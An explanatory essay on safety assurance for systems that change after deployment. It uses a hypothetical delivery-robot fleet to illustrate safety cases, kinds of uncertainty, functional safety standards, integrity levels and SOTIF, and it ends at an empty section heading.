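# Safety assurance methods for systems that change in operation, and what they leave uncovered

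## What changes in a system after release, and what a safety argument must show

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to give people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Makers of cars, medical devices and industrial robots have traditionally done most of this work before release. They analyse the design, test it and write down why they believe it is safe enough. A regulator or the company's own management then decides on that basis whether the product may go into use.

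A safety argument made before release describes the product at one moment. Afterwards, brake pads wear thin, the manufacturer updates the software, and a city rebuilds a junction. Each test result came from a particular version of the product in particular surroundings, and once either changes, the result may no longer apply to the product in use. The change need not make the product more dangerous, and new software may well be better than the old, but the existing tests were of the old version. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the approach works if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. Yet Diemert and Weber (2022) observe in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that engineers have historically treated the safety argument as a static document, finished before deployment.

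### Safety, risk and hazard

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than protection from every danger, as the word often means in everyday speech. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. The probability depends on how far people are exposed, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A delivery robot that rolls off the kerb as a school empties poses a much greater risk than one that does so at three in the morning, because more people are exposed. Some risk always remains in a machine that does anything useful, and Diemert and Weber remark that a parcel robot would be safest if it never left the garage.

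The tolerable level of risk is a social judgement, and it changes. The National Academies note that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military use, and ISO/IEC advise reviewing the level as technology and knowledge develop. Laws can also change it. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) describes a proposed ordinance that would limit delivery robots to 8 mph on pavements and 6 mph in designated busy areas, with a final vote due on 17 November 2026. Under such a rule, a robot that travels everywhere at 7 mph would become unacceptable in the busy areas, even though the robot itself had not changed.

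"Hazard" has two meanings in this literature. ISO/IEC defines it as any potential source of harm, which includes a battery or a heavy moving object. Diemert and Weber adopt a narrower definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a hazard is a state of the system that, together with adverse conditions around it, can lead to harm. The narrower definition suits changing systems better because both the system's state and the conditions around it can change. For example, a robot with two wheels over the edge of the kerb is in a hazardous state, which leads to an accident if a bus is coming but not if the street is empty. The definition also implies that nobody can establish safety by looking at a component alone. A test bench can measure a brake's reliability, but whether the brake is reliable enough depends on the hill, the load and who is standing at the bottom.

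### The safety case and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its top-level claim might be "the robot does not roll off the pavement into traffic". Engineers break this claim down into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as test results, analyses, inspection reports and field records. The use and environment affect what the argument must show. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two physically identical humanoid robots, one working in a retirement home and the other in a factory. The hazards and the measures against them differ, so a good safety argument for the factory robot may not apply to the one in the retirement home.

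An assumption is a statement that a safety argument needs but does not prove. The makers of a delivery robot may assume that kerbs are grey, or that a remote helper will respond to a stuck robot within half a minute. If a change makes an assumption false, the problem can go unnoticed because no test fails. This is worse if nobody wrote the assumption down. Diemert and Weber note that in industries whose standards do not require a documented safety case, test and inspection results accumulate, but the reasons they show the system is safe are known only to the people involved. If a kerb is later painted red, no one in such an industry can look up whether the argument needed it to be grey.

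The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) for which the designers built the system, and it includes many assumptions about the outside world. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of what were then draft UN rules on automated driving, lists a description of this domain among the things a manufacturer must supply. A narrow domain makes the safety argument easier. For example, a company might let its robots out only in fair weather, on selected downtown streets with pavements of consistent size and appearance. The robots are then less useful, and much uncertainty remains even on those streets. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems will always stay within their intended domain, so the argument must also show what happens when a system leaves it and no human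 can sensibly take over.

### The parts that change, and what changes them

For a machine that works among people, it helps to distinguish seven parts. Hardware is the physical machine, including its motors, brakes and sensors. Software is the code that programmers wrote and its settings. Learned parameters are the numbers that a machine-learning model acquires from training data, and they can change completely without any change to the code. The environment is the street, the weather and the law. People include customers, passers-by and the company's own staff, and they can cause harm in different ways. In the National Academies' examples, a passenger blocks a sensor by accident, while a controller loses track of the situation and acts wrongly. Other systems are the machines and networks that the product encounters or depends on. The task is the job that the machine has to do.

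The cause of a change matters as much as the part it affects, because the cause largely determines who knows about the change and when. Parts wear gradually, and engineers can often predict the wear from records of similar parts. The maker decides when to release an update and can test it beforehand. Changes in the surroundings come from others, such as a city council or a competitor, who may have no reason to tell the maker.

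Self-adaptation is the least familiar cause of change after release. A self-adaptive system has a managing part that monitors the working part and its surroundings, and changes the working part's configuration during operation. A robot whose configuration is fixed when it leaves the factory is not self-adaptive in this sense, even if it drives autonomously. If a robot does adapt, its maker may learn of an adjustment only afterwards, or never. How much this matters depends on what the robot adjusts. For example, a voice interface that adapts to the local accent is unlikely to affect steering. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four classes by their effect on safety and on the safety case. The adaptation mechanism itself can also go wrong. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) reports a grouping of the sources of uncertainty in such systems that lists the adaptation functions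 separately from the models, goals, environment, resources and managed system.

### A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots

Diemert and Weber open their paper with a parcel delivery robot that must find the edge of the pavement in a city that decides to paint some kerbs bright red. Suppose one company builds and runs 1,000 such robots. Each steers by camera, brakes for obstacles and calls a remote human helper when stuck. The company wrote a sound safety case before launch, and seven things happen afterwards.

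| Change | Part affected | Cause | What the original safety case relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Brakes wear | Hardware | Wear | Stopping distances from tests on new brakes |
| (b) A city paints its kerbs red | Environment | Surroundings | Kerbs that look like those in the training images |
| (c) The company installs a new perception model | Learned parameters, some software | Maker's update | Detection tests on the old model |
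| (d) The robot retunes its own controller | Software settings | Self-adaptation | Steering and braking tests at the factory settings |
| (e) Each remote helper must serve more robots | People | Company's decision | Helpers' response times at the old workload |
| (f) Another firm's robots share the pavement | Other systems | Surroundings | Obstacles that stand still or move as pedestrians do |
| (g) The fleet gets a new task in a new city | Task and environment | Company's decision | Evidence from the first task in the first city |

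Changes (e) and (g) begin as business decisions and can go ahead without new code, so a company that looks for safety consequences only when it releases software would miss both. In change (b), the robot works as designed but still fails to see the kerb. This is a shortfall of specification or performance rather than a malfunction.

Real operators face similar changes, several at a time. In NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive of Serve, an American operator, tells investors that the company has 2,000 robots in 40 cities. The chief executive also says that the robots became 13% faster in a quarter, that better autonomy is reducing the cost of their support staff, and that the company has just launched in Gold Coast, Australia, its first market abroad. An improvement in one part of a system can make safety evidence about another part out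 of date. With the same brakes on the same surface, for example, braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the 13% applies to the speed at which a robot begins to brake, its braking distance increases by about 28% (1.13² ≈ 1.28), and brake tests from the previous quarter no longer apply.

Serve's delivery robots joined Coco Robotics' on Chicago's pavements in autumn 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. In March 2026, a robot from each company smashed the glass of a bus shelter within a few days. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* reported that Coco had announced a new visual positioning system less than two weeks before. Neither company had explained its crash at that point, and the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. But with a change that recent, an investigator has to ask which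 version the robot was running and which of the older records describe that version.

The changes also interact. Red kerbs could make hundreds of robots stop and call for help on the same morning, just after the company has given each helper more robots to look after. A controller that retunes itself to make up for weak brakes could hide the wear from the mechanics. And a fleet can fail in ways that a single robot can't. A flaw in a shared perception model is present in all 1,000 robots at once, unlike a worn brake, which endangers the people near one machine. Coco had a mild fleet-wide problem in Chicago in the summer of 2026 that a test of one robot on an empty pavement could not have produced. By the company's account in ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), an error made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, and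 they clogged the pavement in a cluster.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Changes like these leave the company unsure of different things, which need different remedies. Gansch and Adee, two engineers at Bosch, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty by where they arise in a model of the world (*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, 2023). They illustrate them with a universe that contains two planets. An astronomer who repeatedly records the planets' positions can build a statistical model that gives the probability of finding a planet in any region of space.

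Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that such a model represents. Even with exact probabilities, the astronomer cannot determine from them where the planet is at this instant. In the fleet, brake life varies from robot to robot. Even if the company knows the exact distribution of lifetimes, it may still be unable to predict which robot's pads will wear out next Tuesday, but it can plan for the variation with inspections and a margin in the stopping distance.

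Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of something already in the model. The astronomer's probabilities differ somewhat from the true ones because they come from a finite number of sightings, and each new sighting narrows the gap. For the fleet, the plainest example is the new perception model. The engineers know that it will sometimes miss a kerb, and their calculations include the miss rate, but they do not yet know its value.

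Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on the analyst. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) classes changeable weather or traffic as aleatory when it simply varies, and as epistemic when engineers have modelled it badly or tested too little in it. Similarly, if the company starts to record how hilly each robot's route is, it can predict some of the variation in brake life that had looked like chance.

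Ontological uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. The two planets might one day move in a way that neither past sightings nor Newton's equations for two bodies can explain, because a third planet is pulling on them. For the fleet, the red kerb is an example if nobody at the company ever considered that kerb colour could vary. Usage differs between authors, which can mislead readers. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) applies "ontological" to uncertainty inherent in the world that would remain even with complete information, which is close to what most safety engineers mean by aleatory.

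Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Burton and Herd, describes it as uncertainty about the confidence that a claim holds or will hold, and links it to residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. In change (e), for example, suppose the safety case argues that a robot which loses sight of the kerb will stop, and that a helper will then guide it. The company has tested the stopping and timed the helpers. Together, those results establish the claim only if calls for help arrive more or less independently, and perhaps no one wrote that assumption into the argument. Overlooking a fact about the world usually leaves a gap of this kind, but an argument can also fail when every relevant fact is known, for instance when it treats success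 in a simulator as proof of success on a wet pavement. The problem is far from solved for machines that rely on learning. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in such arguments and expect their proposed extensions, taken together, to close the gaps only partly.

### What more data can and cannot do

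Coco described its bus-shelter crash as the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. If such collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, one collision in a million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about one in 180,000 miles to one in 40 million. Ten collisions in ten million miles would give the same average, but the range would narrow to between one in 540,000 miles and one in 2.1 million. The additional data would reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) lists other ways to reduce it, including better models, expert judgement and validation.

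However, the calculation depends entirely on the rate being constant, which means the last mile must be like the first. This cannot be assumed for a fleet whose software, speed and streets change.

The limit shows up clearly in a small model of the kerb problem. Say the engineers know of two kinds of kerb, concrete and granite. The probability that a robot rolls off the pavement at a given kerb is then

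P(off) = P(off | concrete) × P(concrete) + P(off | granite) × P(granite)

where P(off | concrete) is the probability of rolling off at a concrete kerb and P(concrete) is the share of kerbs that are concrete. More miles sharpen all four numbers on the right. A new perception model, change (c), alters the chance of rolling off at each kind of kerb, so the engineers must measure that again. A new city, change (g), alters the shares. Both are work, but the engineers can see from the formula what work to do.

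A kerb painted red is still concrete, so the model classes it as concrete and applies the figure that the engineers measured on grey kerbs. The resulting estimate is as precise as before, but wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) makes the general point that whatever lies outside a model's chosen categories does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the model at all. Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the essay's prose, but readers can easily check the reasoning without trusting either of them. The essay retells the story of a turkey that grows more confident of the farmer's goodwill with every feeding, and is most confident on the morning before the holiday. Another million miles past grey kerbs would likewise raise the company's confidence without testing the estimate for red ones.

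Data can still expose an omission if the robots encounter what the model omits and somebody recognises it, just as the third planet eventually disturbs the orbits. Gansch and Adee therefore regard observation in the field as a better remedy for ontological uncertainty than extra tolerance in the design, since designers can allow only for what they already know. Recognising the omission is harder than encountering it. If each missed red kerb is logged under "poor light", every further record supports the wrong explanation, and no calculation within the old model would show that red kerbs need a line of their own. Once an engineer adds that line, the ontological gap becomes an ordinary epistemic one, with a miss rate that tests can measure.

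### Three questions for every method

Engineers and regulators have developed many methods for building and maintaining safety arguments, most of them in response to a particular kind of accident. Three questions help show what each method can do for a fleet that changes. The first is which safety goal it serves, since protection against a broken brake requires different evidence from protection against a tired helper. The second is which part of the changing system it covers, from the hardware to the task. The third is what it assumes will stay fixed, which can often be found in its definitions. For example, a method that defines a malfunction as a departure from the specification assumes that the specification still suits the streets where the fleet operates.

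## Functional safety: protection against malfunctions

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions. For example, a brake may seize, a sensor cable may break or a program may send the wrong command, making the machine do something its designers did not intend. The main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, originated in process industries such as chemicals. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard on the subject.

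The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508. IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Carmakers use an adaptation of IEC 61508 called ISO 26262. That standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems but excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when everything in it works. Change (b), the red kerbs, therefore falls outside ISO 26262 and belongs to SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality. ISO 26262 is also limited to series-production road vehicles, which a pavement robot isn't, so the delivery company would more naturally start from IEC 61508 and borrow from the car industry where that helps.

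Both standards are under revision. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue still lists it as in development. The third edition clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers engineers to outside guidance. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of the next edition, which covers change management among other topics.

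### Random failures and systematic faults

Engineers in this field classify failures by how they arise. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as wear, corrosion or cracking, and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance that causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur together. The ILO Encyclopaedia's examples of such conditions include a particular combination of inputs, a state of the environment and an operator's wrong entry.

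Engineers assign failure rates only to random failures. If a company runs thousands of identical relays in similar conditions, it can count how many fail per million hours and expect roughly the same rate next year. But if the robots' software mishandles a command to brake while reversing, every robot will fail whenever it receives that command, and only then. The frequency of these failures depends on how often the robots brake in reverse, so it would rise if the company moved the fleet to a city full of dead-end alleys, even with the same code. Engineers can still estimate a frequency for one pattern of use, but it depends on the streets as well as the software.

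The standards therefore require more rigorous work on software where the risk is higher. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, that all software faults count as systematic, and that no metric exists for how effective the prescribed software measures are. An engineer who follows the standards has good reason for confidence in the program but does not obtain a failure rate for it.

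Systematic faults matter more than this might suggest. IEC reports a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of incidents, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases (20% is about seven incidents), and they come from plants rather than robots. Still, 20% is a large share for changes after commissioning, which many companies treat as routine.

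### From a hazard to a tested brake

The method starts by identifying what could go wrong and ends with evidence that the design deals with it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a study that shows the early steps in detail. It applies ISO 26262 to a generic design for automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane.

The analysts first define the system's boundary and list its functions. They then combine each function with a set of guide words and ask how each malfunction would affect the vehicle. The study uses seven guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. Applied to the delivery robot's brakes, these identify obvious hazards, such as the robot rolling into the road after a "loss of function", and less obvious ones, such as "not requested" braking that stops the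 robot suddenly on a crossing in front of a turning lorry.

Next the analysts rate each hazard and turn it into a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the robot stops before the kerb edge when commanded". Each goal gets its hazard's rating, or the strictest rating if it covers several hazards. Engineers then use the goals to derive requirements for individual parts, for example that the robot must detect a loss of braking force within 0.2 seconds and apply a second brake. They choose design measures to meet these requirements, such as the redundancy, fault detection, plausibility checks and driver warnings mentioned in the study. Finally they verify that the company built the system correctly. The National Academies distinguish this from validation, which checks whether the company built the right system.

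### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 rates each safety function with a safety integrity level, or SIL. A safety function is an action, such as braking at the kerb, that a system takes to prevent or limit a hazardous event. Safety integrity is the probability that the function works when needed. The standard gives two sets of bands, one for functions that operate often or continuously and one for functions needed only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown valve. The last column below is based on 1,000 robots that each run ten hours a day, for a total of 3.65 million hours a year.

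| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (rare use) | Risk reduction (rare use) | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet (frequent use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 3.7 to 37 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 0.37 to 3.7 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.037 to 0.37 |
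| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 0.004 to 0.037 |

The risk-reduction column is the easiest to use. In IEC's example, a plant without protection would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 brings this down to about once in 800 years. The fleet column shows how low per-hour failure rates add up across many machines. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a brake controller in the SIL 2 band could fail dangerously three times a year. Doubling the fleet would double that number with the same controller.

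High integrity is also less than the whole of safety. Fowler makes the point with a short equation:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from loss − risk from corruption

The maximum is what the safety function would achieve if it never failed. Loss means that the function doesn't act when it should, and corruption means that it acts wrongly and creates a new danger. Suppose that without kerb protection the fleet would roll off the pavement 1,000 times a year, and that a flawless protection function would prevent 980 of these accidents. In the other 20, the kerb comes into view too late. If the real function fails to act five times and causes one new accident by braking in the wrong place, it reduces the total by 980 − 5 − 1 = 974, which leaves 26 accidents. Perfect electronics would prevent six of these. The other 20 depend on what the function does and how well it does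 it, and their number grows if a city paints its kerbs red. Fowler criticises some rail and air-traffic standards for concentrating on accidents like the six and neglecting those like the 20.

### A rating that rises while the machine stays the same

Carmakers rate hazards on a different scale, the automotive safety integrity level or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The rating combines severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm). For the highest severity class, which covers life-threatening and fatal injuries, ISO 26262 gives these ratings:

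| Exposure | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

As a rule of thumb, "normally controllable" means that at least 90% of people would avoid the harm, and "simply controllable" means that at least 99% would. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes controllability as the ability of a driver or passenger to override the automation and avoid injury. A delivery robot has no driver or passenger on board, but the company can apply the same reasoning to its remote helpers.

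A fault could keep the drive motor pushing after a command to stop and send the robot towards the road. The injury could be fatal, and the robots spend most of the day beside traffic, so severity and exposure are both in the top class. A helper can cut the power. If helpers with ten robots each do so in time in 95 out of 100 tr cases, the hazard is normally controllable and is rated C. If the figure falls to 80 out of 100 after change (e), when the company gives each helper thirty robots, the same hazard is difficult to control and is rated D.

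The motor controller has not changed, but the target for random hardware failures that violate the safety goal has tightened from below 10⁻⁷ per hour to below 10⁻⁸. A controller that comfortably met the old target may have a failure rate several times higher than the new one allows. The company can improve the controller, lower the robots' speed until the likely injury is milder, or go back to giving the helpers fewer robots. But it will do none of these unless someone recognizes that a staffing decision affects a rating in an engineering file. A company that had assumed from the start that no helper would react in time would have built to D and had nothing to revise.

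### Principles for software, and where learning strains them

Standards for software safety differ between industries, but they share a core. Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, condensed it into what they call the "4+1" principles:

- Engineers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.
- They preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
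- They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
- They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself may introduce.
- The "+1": their confidence in the other four is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

This work is demanding but familiar for the code that compares wheel speed with a brake command, while the robot's learned kerb detector causes problems at every step. Its safety requirement ("detect every kerb within three metres") is easy to write in English but very hard to write for a computer, because nobody can define a kerb in terms of pixels. The National Academies give the same example with a car in an image. Breaking the requirement down is just as hard. In conventional software, designers write several layers of specification between the requirement and the code, and reviewers can compare each layer with the one above. A learned detector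 has thousands of labelled pictures instead of those layers. The National Academies conclude that specification by data is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input.

Engineers must rely on testing to show that the kerb detector meets its requirement, because mathematical proof methods have not scaled to large networks. Testing can also miss hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. The National Academies describe a program that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background, and it would have passed any test in which the bears stood in snow. A kerb detector might similarly have learned to recognise the gutter's shadow instead of the kerb, and would then fail at noon, when there is little shadow.

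Proportionate confidence is the hardest to provide. Adler and Klaes compare the SIL 4 target, a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand, with the error rates of common image classifiers, which in 2022 they put at between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. The comparison is a little unfair, since a robot sees a kerb in dozens of successive frames and needs to recognise it in only some of them. But the errors in those frames aren't independent, because paint that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause a miss in the next. If they were independent, even a detector that misses one frame in ten would almost never miss ten in a row. Better classifiers will lower the error rates, but they won't make the errors independent.

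### How the standards treat a change

IEC 61508 has a modification phase in its safety lifecycle, the sequence of work from first concept to operation. Under ISO 26262, engineers handle a change by "tailoring" the lifecycle, which means going back to the earliest step the change affects and repeating the work from there.

Engineers use impact analysis to decide how far to go back. Before implementing a change, they list the parts it affects and trace them to the requirements they fulfil, the safety goals behind those requirements and the supporting tests. They repeat the affected tests and analyses, and add new ones if the change brings a new hazard. They usually also run regression tests, which repeat old tests on functions that should have stayed the same. According to IEC (2026), the new edition of the software part of IEC 61508 adds requirements for regression tests.

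All of this depends on configuration control, which means recording which version of every part is in which machine. Without it, engineers can't tell which version a test result applies to. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, extends the practice from hardware and software to data, algorithm development, third-party code and AI tools. For the delivery company, the record would include the images used to train the kerb detector.

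Impact analysis saves work because most changes are local. If a programmer alters the module that reads the battery and nothing in the braking software uses its output, the brake tests remain valid. Impact analysis saves much less work with learned models. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a specific task, changes the model's internal numbers and so makes earlier proofs and validations of it obsolete. An engineer who retrains the kerb detector on a few hundred pictures of red kerbs can't point to the part that deals with grey kerbs and declare it unaffected, and must instead use statistics to judge how much the old evidence still counts.

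### Worn brakes

Functional safety handles changes like (a) best, because engineers can predict how brake pads will wear and decide in advance what to do about it. ISO 26262 covers electronics rather than mechanical parts such as brake pads, but the electronics can monitor the pads.

Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 7 mph (3.1 metres per second), a robot that decelerates at 3 m/s² on new pads needs about 1.6 metres to stop. When wear has reduced the deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs about 2.4 metres. If it must stop within 2 metres, it can detect the wear by comparing the braking it commands with the braking it gets at every ordinary stop, and limit its speed to about 6.3 mph until a mechanic changes the pads. The software has to use the trend over many stops, because a single long stop may be caused by wet leaves.

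Maintenance directly affects the calculated probability of failure. Suppose each robot also has a backup brake that does nothing until the main one fails. A dead backup goes unnoticed until somebody tests it or needs it. If backups fail at a constant rate λ per hour and mechanics test them every T hours, the average probability of finding one dead in an emergency is about λT/2, because a failure goes undetected for half a test interval on average. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a test every 1,000 hours, this is 0.005, within the SIL 2 band. Testing every 5,000 hours instead raises it to 0.025, which puts the same brake in the SIL 1 band.

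The formula also requires a constant failure rate, but the rate rises as parts wear. A thin pad is much more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, so the figure holds only if mechanics replace parts before they wear that far. Analysts often assume good maintenance. The lane-centring study explicitly excludes failures from wrong parts and missed inspections, which is reasonable for a study of electronics, but someone else must then make sure the inspections happen.

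### A repair that disabled the brakes

In 2025 Volvo recalled cars to fix a reversing camera fault with an over-the-air software update. According to NHTSA, the update introduced a defect that could leave a car unable to brake. On 12 June Volvo issued a second recall, for 11,469 plug-in hybrid and electric vehicles in the United States. The brakes could fail if the driver had selected a mode that slows the car by regenerative braking, and then coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without touching a pedal. NHTSA knew of one serious incident. InsideEVs, a news site, reported that the fault was in version 3.5.14 of the brake control module's software.

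This fault was almost purely systematic. Nothing had worn out, and any car with that software would be at risk on a long enough hill, though on flat roads it could run for years without a symptom. A failure rate measured in the Netherlands would not have predicted the risk in Colorado. The choice of tests after an update depends heavily on the impact analysis. An engineer who thinks of the update as a camera repair will test the camera, and will repeat the brake tests only after seeing that the package also affects the brake module. Even then, the tests would have revealed the fault only if they included 100 seconds of coasting with no pedal pressed.

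The recall also raised two problems of configuration control. First, Volvo Cars' instructions to retailers extended the recall to certain cars from model years 2020 to 2024 that had received a replacement brake module. This was probably because spare modules carried the faulty software, so a workshop could have introduced the defect into an older car by replacing the part. Second, on 15 July, more than a month after the recall, about 1,000 cars, roughly 9% of the total, still lacked the corrected version. During those weeks, a safety argument for the corrected software applied only to the cars that had received it. The delivery company has an advantage because it owns its robots and can keep any that have missed an update in the depot.

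### Does the method need a complete specification?

A malfunction is a departure from intended behaviour, so someone must first specify that behaviour. Critics see this as the method's basic weakness. The National Academies write that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge" of the system and its constraints. Nobody has such knowledge of a city pavement. Adler and Klaes add that a safety function may act exactly as specified and still be unsafe in a case its engineers did not foresee. Their example is a mobile robot whose evasive manoeuvres are wrong for an unforeseen kind of moving object.

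The objection is partly unfair to IEC 61508. The standard lists incorrect specifications and omitted safety functions among the causes of systematic failure, and the 44% in the British study shows that practitioners have long known how often specifications are wrong. Functional safety addresses these errors through reviews, hazard analysis and independent checks. These work well for a pressure vessel, where a competent team can list most of what might happen, but much less well on a street. A guide word like "less than intended" helps the analyst work through the ways a known function can fail, but it won't help them foresee that a city might repaint its kerbs. ISO 26262 explicitly excludes nominal performance from its scope, so it doesn't close this gap.

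Defenders of functional safety reply that every other safety method depends on it. A robot may recognise a red kerb and still roll into the road if its brake controller has failed. A remote helper can stop it only if the radio link and the power switch work, and the hardware and software of an automatic guard that monitors for danger can also malfunction. The reply is correct, but the claim has become modest. The method can justify confidence that a robot will do what its engineers specified, as long as maintenance, staffing and use stay as the analysis assumed. For the delivery company, the method covers the worn brakes well. It covers the overloaded helpers if somebody reopens the rating, and a software update if the impact analysis finds everything the update affects.

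## Safety when nothing is broken: SOTIF

The safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance falls short, even though nothing has broken. It also covers hazards from foreseeable misuse. The main standard is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a companion to the functional safety standard ISO 26262.

A delivery robot's camera shows the difference between functional safety and SOTIF. If a cable breaks and the image goes black, the camera has malfunctioned. Functional safety covers this case, and engineers can make the robot check for a dead image and stop. But if the robot turns towards a low winter sun, the kerb can disappear in the glare even though the camera meets its data sheet and the software runs as written. Fitting a new camera of the same model would not fix this.

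ISO acknowledges that one could call such a shortfall a systematic fault, but it keeps the subjects separate because the remedies differ. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, whereas ISO 21448 is about whether that function is safe.

Like ISO 26262, the standard formally applies only to series-production road vehicles. It covers those whose safety depends on using sensors and complex software to interpret their surroundings. The delivery company can still use the method. The standard also covers remote assistance that could lead to hazards, but it excludes attacks and deliberate abuse. It is not intended for functions such as airbags, for which manufacturers already have trusted tests.

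### Insufficiencies, triggers and misuse

An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the engineers wrote down. ISO's example is a vehicle that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign in the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a processor that is too slow. Either can remain in a machine for years without harming anyone, with or without the maker's knowledge.

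A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a latent insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition. For the robot in the glare, the insufficiency is the camera's poor tolerance of bright light, and the triggering condition is the low sun.

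Misuse means using a system in a way its maker or operator did not intend. It includes mistakes and overconfidence but not attempts to cause harm. ISO distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself set off hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which makes the behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. A driver commits direct misuse by switching on a motorway function in town, where it doesn't react to stop signs, and indirect misuse by falling asleep while supposed to be supervising the car. In the robot fleet, a helper might send a robot down a street outside its operational design domain to save time (direct), or stop watching the screen because the robots rarely need help (indirect).

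### What people intend and what they specify

The company wants its robots to stay on the pavement, but its engineers specified a detector that recognises kerbs like those in the training images. A human courier would know without being told that a red kerb is still a kerb. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap. People's intentions are implicit and ambiguous, and they cover more situations than any explicit specification. Burton and McDermid trace the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines that lack their understanding of context.

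ISO 21448 can obscure this gap because it defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality". By that definition, a robot that drives over a red kerb may be doing what its makers intended. The standard treats this problem as an insufficiency of specification.

Change (b), the red kerbs, widens the gap even though nobody edits the specification. Before the city started painting its kerbs, "kerbs like those in the training images" and "kerbs in this city" were nearly the same set, so the company could substitute one for the other.

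### Four areas and a loop

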